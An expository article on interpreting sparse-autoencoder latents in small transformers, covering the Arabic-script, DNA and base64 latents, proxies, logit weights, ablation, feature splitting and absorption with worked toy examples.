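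Statisticians would call the 81% figure "precision". They use "specificity" for the share of irrelevant tokens on which a detector does not fire. Specificity would be useless here, because even a latent that fired on a random 1% of tokens would have a specificity of 99%.

Counting activations also overstates the importance of weak ones, because in a one-layer model a latent's effect grows with its activation. The researchers therefore also weighted the histogram by activation strength. Suppose a latent fires on 100 tokens: 24 at strength 0.5, of which 6 are Arabic, and 76 at strength 6, of which 75 are Arabic. Arabic script accounts for 81% of the activations by count, but 97% (453 of 468) when they are weighted by strength. In the actual weighted plot for A/1/3450, most of the activation likewise falls on Arabic script.

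The researchers cared most about the claim of high specificity, because it rules out the usual kind of mixed unit. A neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean could not have 98% of its strong activations in one script.

### Sensitivity and the gaps at "al-"

A latent that fires mostly on Arabic script can still miss most of it. In 100 million tokens, about 130,000 would be Arabic script. If a latent with 81% specificity fired on 100,000 tokens, it would catch 81,000 of the Arabic tokens, or 62%. If it fired on 50,000, it would catch 31%. The strong examples on its dashboard could look identical in both cases.

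Bricken and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between the activation of A/1/3450 and the proxy, thresholded at zero, over 40 million tokens. This correlation falls when the latent fires on other text or misses Arabic text, so it combines specificity and sensitivity in one number.

To understand the misses, the researchers read a random sample, in which A/1/3450 failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "ال" ("al-"), the Arabic word for "the". Another latent, A/1/3134, fired in exactly those places. A third, A/1/3399, fires on the first byte of split letters, where A/1/3450 does not. The dictionary therefore represents Arabic script with several latents, and "fires on Arabic script" is too broad a description of any one of them. The dashboard for A/1/3450 can't show how the latents divide the script, so the researchers used a second kind of page, which starts from a text and displays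 every latent active on each token.

Few latents have a proxy this convenient. Tian and colleagues instead gave a language model 15 short texts on which a latent fires, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. They applied this test to a dictionary of about one million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

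Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it, so poor texts do not explain the failures. The sensitivity test left out rare latents and those that often stopped firing when their texts were shortened, which together made up nearly four fifths of the sample. The finding that 6% of clear-looking latents had poor sensitivity may not hold for the latents left out.

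Some misses follow a pattern that *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire and a more specific latent fires instead.

### Logit weights

The next panel lists the tokens whose scores the latent raises and lowers most. For latent i in the one-layer model, the logit weights are

**w**ᵢ = **d**ᵢ W_down π L W_unembed

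The calculation follows the latent's direction **d**ᵢ through the rest of the model:

1. W_down holds the output weights of the MLP layer. It turns the 512 numbers of **d**ᵢ into the 128 numbers that the latent adds to the residual stream for each unit of activation.
2. π and L stand in for layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its output. π subtracts the mean, and L multiplies each entry by a fixed amount, although the true scaling varies from token to token.
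3. W_unembed turns the result into one number for every token in the vocabulary.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the weights have no natural zero. The researchers shifted them to make each latent's median weight zero.

For A/1/3450, most weights form a large peak around zero. A much smaller peak far to the right consists of Arabic characters and tokens that help form them, especially d8 and d9, the first bytes of many Arabic letters. The gap between the peaks is informative because every latent has ten most-boosted tokens, and in many cases these could be just the upper end of the noise around zero.

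Bricken and colleagues give three ways logit weights could exaggerate a latent's importance. The weights might be too small to matter even when multiplied by the activation. The fixed approximation to layer normalization might be poor. Or the latent might fire only where other parts of the model make the boosted tokens extremely unlikely. As an example of this third case, an activation of 6 and a logit weight of 0.5 add 3 to a token's score, which multiplies its odds relative to a token with zero weight by about 20. A token with a probability of one in a million would rise to only about one in 50,000.

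### Ablation and pinning

The researchers tested the latent's effect on real text by ablating it. They ran the transformer on a passage up to the MLP layer and used the autoencoder to compute the activation of A/1/3450 on each token. They then replaced each activation vector **x** with **x** − fᵢ**d**ᵢ and ran the rest of the model. This removes only that latent's contribution and keeps whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so reconstruction error does not distort the result.

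The dashboard underlines a token in blue if the latent helped the model predict it, and in red if the latent made the prediction worse. If the latent is active on the second token of a passage and helps predict the third, the second token has an orange background and the third has a blue underline. In this transformer, the latent can directly affect only the prediction of the next token, because no attention block follows the MLP layer.

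In one short passage, A/1/3450 was active on every token. Removing it worsened the prediction of every token in Arabic script and improved the prediction of a full stop. Removing it had the same effects, but smaller, in passages where it was about half as active. The only tokens it made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

These results show that the logit weights have a practical effect, at least for the passages on display. A weak ablation result would be harder to interpret, because when several latents boost the same tokens, as in Arabic text, removing one may change little. The underlines also cover only the tokens that came next, not the alternatives that the latent made more or less likely.

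Pinning a latent tests how it affects the model's output. The researchers gave the transformer the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, which it would normally continue by counting. They then fixed A/1/3450 at the highest activation they had observed while the model generated text. The output fitted the Arabic-script interpretation. This shows that the latent can cause such output even when nothing in the prompt suggests Arabic. It is weaker evidence of what the latent normally does, because the latent would rarely be this active in the middle of a list of numbers.

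Effects on the output are independent evidence because the autoencoder was not trained on them, as is also true of Claude's test of boosted tokens. Arabic text differs so much from English that the MLP activations might contain a direction for it even if the model didn't use it, and the texts that activate it would still look perfect. But that direction can raise the scores of Arabic characters only through the transformer's own output weights.

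The latents of the transformer with shuffled weights scored well on Claude's activation test, but on the test of boosted tokens, Claude's median accuracy for them was 50%, no better than guessing.

### Comparison with neurons

A sparse autoencoder could produce a convincing latent by copying a neuron that was already easy to interpret. Bricken and colleagues looked for such a neuron in several ways. Among the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron in the layer, Arabic script appeared in just one example for one neuron, and 18 of that neuron's other examples were in English.

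The latent's direction has 512 coefficients, one for each neuron, and 27 of them have an absolute value of at least 0.1. A direction that copied one neuron would have one coefficient of 1 and the rest 0, while a direction spread evenly over all 512 neurons would have coefficients of about 0.04. The three coefficients with the largest absolute values are negative, so the latent is associated with lower activity in those neurons.

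Coefficients can mislead because some neurons have larger activations than others, so the researchers also searched for the neuron whose activity correlates most strongly with the latent's. That neuron, A/neurons/489, responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic accounts for a small fraction of its activity, and the tokens it boosts most include Russian and Korean ones. The mixture makes sense under superposition, because a passage is seldom in two of these languages at once and they can therefore share a neuron with little interference. Someone who examined the transformer neuron by neuron would probably never notice that the model treats Arabic script separately.

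Newer dashboards often include the coefficients. Neuronpedia, a public website with dashboards for many models, has a latent for "Arabic characters and symbols" from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Its largest coefficient is 0.13, which is 0.6% of the total size of all its coefficients. This shows that the latent isn't a copy of a single neuron, but a direction can be spread across many neurons and still be meaningless.

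### The matching latent in the second model

The latent in B/1 that best matches A/1/3450 is B/1/1334, with an activation correlation of 0.91. It also fires on Arabic script, and Arabic characters again form a separate group among its logit weights. The correlation between the two latents' logit weights is only 0.23 because, as with the "pone" latent, many of the weights are close to zero.

B/1/1334 is more specific than A/1/3450 at activations between 0 and 1, so a latent can detect Arabic script without at least some of A/1/3450's weak activations on other text. Those activations may come from the particular dictionary or transformer, but the comparison doesn't show which, because both differ.

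### Weak activations in the DNA and Hebrew latents

Interpretations fail most often on weak activations. But a mismatch between a latent and its proxy can also come from flaws in the proxy, as it does for two other latents in A/1.

The latent A/1/2937 fires on DNA sequences, which are long strings of the capital letters A, C, G and T. Its proxy models DNA as a random string in which each letter has a probability of one quarter. Because a token such as "CAT" also occurs elsewhere, the proxy is always computed over at least two tokens together. All ten random examples with activations above 6 were DNA, but at low activations the latent often fired where the proxy did not.

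The researchers read a random selection of these disagreements and found that the latent was right in all but two. The proxy rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space. It also rejected the opening characters in "5'-TCT", which are not DNA but indicate that DNA will follow. An ablation confirmed that the latent helped to predict the letters after them. The latent's real misses were mostly at the beginning of a sequence, before it had started to fire.

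The weak activations of A/1/416, which fires on Hebrew, are less specific than its strong ones. Some fall on other languages, especially those with their own scripts. Most of the apparent errors among the strong activations seem to be spaces and punctuation, which the proxy doesn't count as Hebrew. Another latent, A/1/1016, fires on the first byte of split Hebrew letters and predicts the byte that completes them, which may explain why A/1/416 misses some Hebrew text.

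| Latent | Text | Correlation with the proxy | Correlation with its match in B/1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/1/3450 | Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| A/1/2937 | DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| A/1/416 | Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |

The Hebrew latent has by far the lowest correlation with its proxy, but it matches its counterpart in the second model as closely as the other latents match theirs. A low proxy correlation is therefore a reason to read the cases where the latent and its proxy disagree, but it isn't enough on its own to reject the latent.

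### The illusion from top examples

Before sparse autoencoders, researchers often interpreted a neuron by reading the few texts that activated it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can be misleading. They looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. For questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to people asking what a song means. For sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to historical events, or to sentences that begin with a date. For sentences from novels, the top examples had characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

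To see whether this was common, the researchers mixed the top sentences of 25 neurons with those of 33 random directions and with 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top set or a random one. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the random sets. Across four datasets, the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each.

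A clear theme among the top examples is therefore no evidence that a direction represents anything in the model, since random directions produce themes just as clear. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from one neighbourhood and share a topic. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so the neighbourhood differs between datasets. The annotators' imagination also contributed. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

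The interpretation of A/1/3450 rests on more than ten sentences. The proxy covers every activation in millions of tokens, and the output effects are a separate test that a random direction would be unlikely to pass. Latents that nobody has studied this closely are more exposed to the illusion, especially if their dashboards show only the strongest examples. However, the texts for A/1 all come from the Pile, which is varied, but Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on more than one dataset.

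### Logit weights in deeper models

Logit weights capture nearly all of a latent's effect in the one-layer transformer because its MLP layer comes last. In a model with many layers, the latent's direction also affects later attention blocks and MLP layers. The usual calculation skips these layers and multiplies the direction by the unembedding matrix, so it gives only the direct effect. A latent in a middle layer might help to predict Arabic entirely by activating later neurons that boost Arabic characters. Its logit weights could then be noise, but an ablation would still reveal the effect because it runs all the later layers.

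Liu and Deng (2026) report in *Beyond Activation Patterns* that about a quarter of the latents they studied in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models directly predict output tokens. For the others, a list of boosted tokens may reveal little. One latent on Neuronpedia is labeled as responding to Arabic text, but only two of the ten tokens it boosts most are Arabic, as are two of the ten it suppresses most. Most of the others are fragments of code and unrelated words. These lists neither support nor contradict the label.

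The opposite problem can occur at the very start of a model. Another latent on Neuronpedia, from the input to a model's first layer, strongly boosts "Arabic", "Arab", "Hebrew" and "Persian". The list is useful because it suggests that the latent is for mentions of the language and its speakers, not for the script. But it is a poor guide to what the model will predict next, because "Hebrew" seldom follows the word "Arabic" and every layer of the model has yet to act on the signal.

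### A procedure for any dashboard

The panels vary between websites. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, its dashboards include statistics, the most-boosted and most-suppressed tokens, correlated neurons, top activations and a box for testing one's own text. The following order of work uses the panels that are most common:

1. Check how often the latent fires. If it is dead or extremely rare, there may be too few examples to interpret.
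2. Cover the automatic label and read examples from the whole range of activations. Write down an interpretation specific enough to be wrong, such as "the last byte of an Arabic letter".
3. Find the activation strength below which the interpretation stops fitting, and limit the claim to activations above it.
4. Write new texts that should activate the latent, and others that are similar but should not. For the Arabic latent, these could be a sentence in Urdu, an Arabic sentence in Latin letters and a sentence in Hebrew. Take some texts from a source other than the dashboard's dataset.
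5. Where the latent fails to fire, look up which other latents are active on the same token. One of them may cover the gap.
6. Compare the boosted tokens with the interpretation, and check whether they stand apart from the rest of the logit weights. In a deep model, don't count an incoherent list against the latent.
7. Ablate the latent on ordinary text, and pin it on unrelated text if the tools allow. Without either test, and without clear logit weights, the interpretation describes only when the latent fires.
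8. Uncover the label and treat it as one more guess. A latent from GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia has two, from two different language models. One is "Arabic characters", and the other suggests a problem with character encoding.

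## How one base64 latent became three

A/1, a dictionary with 4,096 latents, has three for base64, as it has several for Arabic script. Base64 writes binary data, such as an image attached to an email, as a string of letters, digits and the signs "+" and "/". A/0, with 512 latents, has only one for base64, A/0/45, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. A/2, with 16,384 latents, has many more. Bricken and colleagues named this pattern feature splitting.

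The researchers first thought the three latents might be a bug. All three fire on base64 and boost plausible continuations such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp", so it was not obvious what the extra two were for.

### Letters, digits and encoded text

A/1/2357 fires mainly on letters in base64 strings, and A/1/2364 fires mainly on single digits. They boost largely the same tokens, except that the digit latent has much lower logit weights for digits.

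Bricken and colleagues traced this difference to the tokenizer, which merges neighbouring digits into one token. It cuts "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp", so a token that consists of a single digit can't be followed by another digit. Ruling out the 10 digits among the 64 possible base64 characters makes each of the other 54 about 19% more likely. The model can therefore improve its predictions slightly even when the string is completely random.

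The remaining latent, A/1/1544, fires on some base64 strings and not on others, with no obvious rule. The clue was the token "ICAgICAg", to which it responds particularly strongly and which decodes to six spaces. Base64 cuts the data into groups of six bits and writes each group as one character. In ASCII, the standard numeric code for English letters and punctuation, a space is 00100000, so three spaces give

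00100000 00100000 00100000 → 001000 000010 000000 100000

The four groups on the right are the numbers 8, 2, 0 and 32, which base64 encodes as I, C, A and g, so six spaces become "ICAgICAg".

This suggested that A/1/1544 responds to base64 strings that encode ASCII text. To check, the researchers decoded the top examples of all three latents. Base64 encodes three bytes as four characters, so a string that starts partway through a group of four decodes to nonsense. For each example, the researchers chose the substring that decoded to the most printable characters. The examples for A/1/1544 contained readable text, and none of those for the other two latents did.

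Chance is an unlikely explanation. Only 95 of the 256 possible bytes are printable ASCII characters, so 12 random bytes would all be printable about once in 150,000 tries. Choosing the best substring makes an all-printable result more likely, but the researchers did the same for all three latents. The check covered only the strongest examples, so the interpretation is less certain for weak activations.

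A one-layer model can distinguish base64-encoded ASCII text from other base64 without decoding it. Every ASCII code begins with a 0, which fixes three of the 24 bits in each group of four base64 characters. The first character of a group, for example, is always a capital letter or a letter from "a" to "f". This makes encoded text more predictable than encoded images or random data.

Together, the three latents seem to cover everything that A/0/45 covers. How the model writes base64 is simpler to explain with the smaller dictionary. A/0/45 boosts tokens such as "Qg" and "zA", which activate it again at the next step. In A/1, the larger dictionary, a digit activates a latent that suppresses digits, so a different latent usually fires next. Bricken and colleagues suggest using a small dictionary to find the general categories of a model's behaviour and a larger one to study the details.

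### Why the base64 proxy fits poorly

The correlation between A/1/2357 and its proxy is only 0.38, compared with 0.74 for the Arabic latent. The proxy is the same kind of score as for Arabic script, but it treats base64 as a random string in which each of the 64 permitted characters has a probability of 1/64. The word "the" consists of permitted characters, but its probability as random base64 is 1 in 262,144. The word is far more common in the dataset, so its score is negative.

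Hexadecimal numbers cause more trouble because the proxy accepts them, although a separate latent, A/1/3817, handles them. They use only digits and the letters A to F, all of which base64 permits, and they look very different from ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues think the low correlation is mostly due to the proxy including strings like these. Splitting must lower the correlation further, because the proxy also counts single digits inside base64, which do not activate A/1/2357.

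The latent itself seems sound. Its activations have a correlation of 0.85 with those of its counterpart in B/1, which is also specific to base64. The most similar neuron, A/neurons/470, has a correlation of only 0.18 with the latent and also responds to code, HTML and parts of web addresses.

### "The" in mathematics and physics

Splitting also occurs in ordinary prose. A/0 has three latents for technical writing. One of them, A/0/341, fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text, but also on other words that can come before a noun, such as "special" and "this". Bricken and colleagues therefore find this latent easier to understand from its effect on the output, which is to predict mathematical noun phrases.

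In A/2, narrower latents predict the vocabulary of particular fields:

| Latent | Kind of text | Words it boosts |
|---|---|---|
| A/0/341 | Mathematical prose in general | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| A/2/15021 | Machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| A/2/4878 | Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| A/2/2609 | Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

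Larger dictionaries also separate "the" from "a", which tend to precede slightly different noun phrases.

*Towards Efficient Feature-Splitting*, a small independent experiment, studied *Gelu-1l*, the one-layer model that Nanda also used. It found a similar case but also showed that a larger dictionary does not always split a given latent. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on the hyphen in many kinds of compound, including "single-camera", "long-standing" and "8-speed". One version with 4,096 latents had a separate latent for hyphens after words that express a count, such as "multi-". This latent responded little to "long-standing" or "3-point".

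Several other dictionaries of the same size, trained in the standard way, did not produce a split that met the experiment's criteria. Training only on data that activated the original latent, about 72% of the dataset, produced such a split with each of three random seeds. The same filtering did not produce one when the dictionary had only 512 latents. Both width and training data mattered in this experiment, though it followed only one latent.

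### Matching latents across dictionaries

To trace how latents split, Bricken and colleagues needed a way to decide which latents in a large dictionary correspond to a given latent in a small one. They used masked cosine similarity, which works as follows:

1. Take two latents with activations f and g, and select only the tokens on which the first one fires.
2. On these tokens, compute the cosine similarity Σfg / √(Σf² × Σg²). It is 1 if the two activations are proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together.
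3. Repeat the calculation on the tokens on which the second latent fires.
4. Keep the larger of the two values, and connect the latents if it exceeds about 0.4.

The mask matters because a narrow latent doesn't fire on most of the tokens that activate a broad one. Suppose a broad latent fires on 1,000 tokens and a narrow one on 100 of the same tokens, all at strength 1. Over all 1,000 tokens, their similarity is 100 / √(1,000 × 100), or about 0.32, which is too low for a connection. With the mask, which keeps only the 100 tokens where the narrow latent fires, the similarity is 1.

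The threshold of 0.4 is lenient. If two latents always fire at the same strength, the masked similarity is the square root of the share of the narrower latent's tokens on which the broader one also fires. An overlap of only 16% is then enough to meet the threshold, so a connection means two latents are related, not that one contains the other. The researchers chose the threshold to keep the graph small enough to read while still showing some of its complexity, and they left out the very rare latents.

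Latents both split and merge as the dictionary grows, so the resulting graph is not a tree. For example, a latent for "the" in physics could connect both to a broader latent for "the" in technical prose and to one for physics text in general. With a threshold this low, some of these connections may reflect only partial overlap.

Another way to match latents is to compare their directions. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) assigns each latent in a larger dictionary to the latent in a smaller one whose decoder direction is most similar. Every latent in the larger dictionary therefore gets exactly one parent, so merging can't appear in the results. Latents without a meaningful parent are assigned one too, and some of the new latents had little in common with their nearest neighbours in meaning or activations. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* likewise reports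 that larger dictionaries learn entirely new latents as well as variants of old ones.

Related latents tend to have directions that lie close together. Bricken and colleagues combined the directions from A/0, A/1 and A/2 and mapped them in two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. The base64 latents formed one tight cluster and the Arabic-script latents formed another.

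### Latents that fire on a single token

Small dictionaries contain many latents that each fire strongly on one token and seem to fire on every occurrence of it. For example, one fires on the token " P" (a space and a capital P) at the start of words that the tokenizer cuts in two, such as "Pattern". Such latents puzzled the researchers because the model can predict what usually follows a given token without its MLP layer, so using the layer for this seemed wasteful.

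Bricken and colleagues concluded that the model has many features for " P", each for a different context, and that a small dictionary merges them into one latent. Larger dictionaries contain several latents for " P", which fire in different contexts and boost different continuations. The researchers found these by inspecting the latents, not with masked cosine similarity.

The different continuations are the important part of this argument, because single-token latents on their own also appear in the transformer with shuffled weights.

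Later work suggests a simpler reason for some of them. *Tokenized SAEs infusing per token biases* finds that a substantial part of an activation vector encodes the original token, even in a larger model such as Gemma 2B. An autoencoder has to reconstruct that part, and a latent for each common token is a direct way to do it. When the researchers supplied this information through a lookup table with one learned vector per token, these simple latents became much less frequent. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which covers 3.5 million latents from five models, finds such latents concentrated in layer 0, at the start of the model. This would make sense if they mostly reflect the input token, because later layers have had more opportunity to add information from the context.

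A large dictionary can have many latents for one token. A/4, which is wider than A/2, has more than a hundred that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues also found many for "a", "of" and full stops, and had not expected any of this. Some latents in the larger dictionaries are even more specific. One in A/2 predicts the "19" in "COVID-19", and a series in A/4 seems to reproduce part of a standard warranty disclaimer from software licences, word by word.

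### Anthropic's conjecture about true features

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an idealised set of "true features" that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary would find. Many of these features form clusters with very similar directions. A small dictionary doesn't have enough latents for every member of a cluster, so it represents the cluster with fewer, less specific ones. A/0/45 would then summarise several true base64 features, and the latents in A/1 would summarise them in more detail.

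The conjecture is that features cluster because they have similar effects on the output. For example, most full stops are followed by a space and a capital letter. If a model has separate features for full stops in several contexts, they should all boost similar tokens, and the easiest way to do this is with similar neuron activations. The digit and letter latents for base64 also share most of their predictions. Features that often occur together might cluster too, but the researchers suspected that similar effects mattered more. The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* had no equivalent of these shared effects, and their features tended to spread out evenly to reduce interference.

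If the conjecture is right, a dictionary that is too small would still give a usable overview of the model, so choosing the correct width matters less. The conjecture would also explain why some latents look strange. A latent for a single token could be a cluster merged into one latent, and a latent with no obvious rule, such as A/1/1544, could be a very specific member of a cluster.

The conjecture is hard to test, because nobody can train an unlimited dictionary. If it holds, the number of latents in use should eventually level off as the dictionary grows. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem with measuring a coastline, whose length keeps growing as the ruler gets shorter. To see whether the number of latents also keeps growing, the researchers trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three simple tasks. Each task is to determine whether the number of ones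 among four bits is odd or even, which limits how many meaningful features a network can have.

With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off as the dictionaries grew from half the hidden width to 16 times that width. With a coefficient of 0.01 the count kept growing, and with a coefficient of 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely. The count can therefore level off, but whether it does depends on the L1 coefficient the researcher chooses. It is unclear whether language has a comparable limit, since rarer latents were still appearing in even the largest dictionaries for the one-layer transformer.

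There may be no finite set of features to find. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that some features may vary continuously along a curve or surface instead of lying along one direction, and suggest this could be why splitting continues. Shi and colleagues cite a model whose representation of how many characters it has counted forms such a curve. A dictionary of straight directions can only approximate the curve piece by piece, and more latents make the pieces shorter. Each piece might look like a sensible latent for a range of counts, but the number of pieces would depend on the dictionary's width.

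The number of latents is not a reliable guide to a feature's importance either. Shi and colleagues review another case, in which a dictionary used 593 latents for the single direction that accounted for the most variation in the activation vectors. Changing the activations along that direction affected the model's behaviour only at the first token. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used only two latents for that direction.

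### Is "the in physics" one unit or two?

The hundred or so latents for "the" raise another doubt about the conjecture. A model could have a single unit for "the" in physics, or it could have separate units for "the" and for physics that the autoencoder has combined into one latent.

These two possibilities correspond to the local and compositional codes in Olah's *Distributed Representations* (2023). His example comes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who described several ways for neurons to represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a local code has 16 neurons, one for each combination, and only one is active at a time. A compositional code has eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and every object activates two of them.

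A compositional code needs fewer units and is easier to interpret, but it limits what the next layer can compute. Olah gives the example of a neuron that should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. With a local code, this takes two positive weights. With a compositional code, a single weighted sum can't do it. The two wanted objects together use the weights for black, white, circle and triangle once each, and so do the two unwanted objects, so both pairs have the same total score. The wanted objects therefore can't both score above a threshold while the unwanted ones both score below it.

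Bricken and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that the transformer has at least some local codes. If separate units represented "the" and physics, their effects on each next token's score would add up. Suppose the model needs to raise the score of "Lagrangian" by 4 after "the" in physics texts, but not after "the" in other texts or after other words in physics texts. The two effects must add up to 4, so at least one must be 2 or more. An increase of 2 would make "Lagrangian" about seven times as likely, relative to an unaffected token, wherever else that unit is active. A single unit for "the" in physics texts can raise the score by 4 without affecting those other contexts.

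Some combinations of token and context are also natural units. "Die" is an article in German but a verb or a noun in English, so it makes sense for a model to represent the two separately. It is less obvious that "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics need different units, since the word means the same in both.

The argument explains why a local code would be useful, but it doesn't establish that the model has one. The specific words that the narrow latents boost don't establish this either, because logit weights in a one-layer model depend linearly on a latent's direction. If the autoencoder had merged a direction for "the" with one for physics, the resulting latent's logit weights would combine those of both directions, and it would also favour physics nouns. A latent whose effects differ clearly from any such combination would be better evidence.

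A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to detect a property in activation vectors, would not settle it, because a probe for physics could succeed on either code. Olah points out that a probe for "red" succeeds on a local code even though no neuron stands for red, because it can add up the neurons for all the red shapes.

The local code may come from how the autoencoder was trained rather than from the transformer. A local code describes each token with fewer active units, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the L1 penalty may push their dictionaries too far toward such codes. If so, a better training method might recover separate latents for "the" and physics from the same transformer.

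*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about L0. Adding a latent for the combination of two properties always lowers L0, even if the combination has no special meaning. The paper therefore proposes minimising the total length of the description, which favours a separate latent only if the two properties occur together often enough. By this standard, many latents for "the" would be hard to justify, because "the" is common in almost every kind of English prose. But the model may use a different code from the one that gives the shortest description of its activations.

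Bricken and colleagues thought the model probably uses local codes to some extent, but left open how much of the splitting those codes explain. The rival explanation is that splitting comes largely from how autoencoders are trained. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), for example, derives splitting from the mathematical conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy.

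## Why dictionaries split: a toy example with dogs and labradors

An example with two features shows how much splitting the training objective can produce on its own.

Suppose a model represents "dog" and "labrador" as two perpendicular unit vectors, **g** and **l**. A token about a labrador has the activation vector **g** + **l**, because every labrador is a dog, and a token about any other dog has the activation vector **g**. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both latents fire at strength 1 on a labrador token.

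### One latent is cheaper than two

The L1 penalty on a labrador token is then (1 + 1)λ = 2λ, where λ is the L1 coefficient. We can replace the labrador latent with one whose direction is (**g** + **l**)/√2, the sum of the two directions scaled to length one. At strength √2, this latent reproduces **g** + **l** without the dog latent. The reconstruction and the width are unchanged, but the penalty falls to about 1.41λ, which lowers the loss on every labrador token by about 0.59λ. Shrinkage makes this reduction slightly smaller but does not remove it.

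The saving depends on the dog latent staying silent on labradors. The following encoder weights achieve this, with the offset and the latents' constants set to zero:

| Latent | Encoder row | Direction | Activation on **g** | Activation on **g** + **l** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | **g** − **l** | **g** | 1 | 0 |
| Labrador | √2 **l** | (**g** + **l**)/√2 | 0 | 1.41 |

The dog latent's encoder row has a negative weight on the labrador direction. This weight cancels the dog component whenever a labrador is present, so the latent fires only for dogs that are not labradors. This is called feature absorption. A reader could not spot it from the texts that activate the latent, because they would all still be about dogs.

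In this dictionary, the cosine similarity is 0.71 between the two latents' directions and −0.71 between their encoder rows. Absorption may therefore be one reason Bricken and colleagues found encoder rows further apart than the matching directions.

Gradient descent could move gradually from the obvious dictionary to the absorbing one without the loss ever rising. Shi and colleagues review a construction by Chanin and colleagues in which a number δ rises from 0 (the obvious dictionary) to 1 (the absorbing one). The dog latent's encoder row is **g** − δ**l**, and the labrador latent's direction is proportional to **l** + δ**g**. The reconstruction is exact at every step. If the directions have length one, the penalty on a labrador token is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Shi and colleagues caution that this covers only one family of dictionaries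 and doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs. The example also contains no superposition, since the two features are at right angles.

### From one breed to several

Splitting follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose that the texts mention three equally common breeds, each with its own direction at right angles to the others and to **g**, and that every dog belongs to one of them. Ignoring shrinkage and the offset, three possible dictionaries compare as follows:

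| Dictionary | Latents | Squared error per dog token | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad latent | 1 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| One latent per breed | 3 | 0 | 1.41 |
| A dog latent and one per breed | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Going from one latent to three removes the error and adds only 0.26λ to the penalty, so a wider dictionary replaces the broad latent with three narrow ones. Adding a general dog latent to these three would only increase the penalty. If some texts mention dogs without naming a breed, a fourth latent is useful, but only for those texts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) therefore treats absorption as splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

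The three breed latents share the component **g**, so any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Their directions form a cluster even though all of the model's features are at right angles to each other. Clusters of related latents are therefore weak evidence for the conjecture that the model itself has many features with similar directions.

The broad latent also mixes dog and breed directions. Its best direction is 0.87 parts dog and 0.29 parts of each breed, because that reduces the error on every dog token. Dorrell shows more generally that if a dictionary has a dog latent and is missing only labradors, the dog latent's direction must include some of the labrador direction, even if the dog and labrador directions are at right angles.

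In this example, the larger dictionary correctly shows that the model represents the breeds separately, but it omits the direction that all dogs have in common. A researcher would be wrong to conclude from the split that the model has no general concept of a dog.

### Till's argument: combinations of independent features

The sparsity penalty also favours combining features that often occur together, even when one doesn't imply the other as labrador implies dog. Demian Till (2024) argued this in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, using a model with three features and a dictionary with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. Ideally, the dictionary would learn one latent per feature, but it may instead learn "1 without 2", "2 without 1" and "1 and 2 together", and leave out feature 3.

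A reader of Till's post asked whether a simple encoder could compute these three latents, and another supplied suitable weights. If an activation vector is written as (strength of feature 1, strength of feature 2), the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) each detect one feature without the other. The row (1, 1) with a constant of −1 detects the pair, since it gives 0 for either feature alone and 1 for both. This works exactly when each feature is either absent or at strength 1. Till notes that if the proportions of the two features vary, the dictionary may use more latents for different mixtures.

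The combination is worth a latent if it is common enough. If the features have strength 1 and shrinkage is ignored, the combined latent lowers the loss by 0.59λ on each token with both features. Leaving out feature 3 raises the loss by 1 − λ on each token where it occurs, because the squared error rises by 1 and the penalty falls by λ. With λ = 0.1, the dictionary without feature 3 has the lower loss if the pair is more than about 15 times as common as feature 3. Common pairs of features in a language model could easily exceed this ratio, since some features occur less than once in a million tokens.

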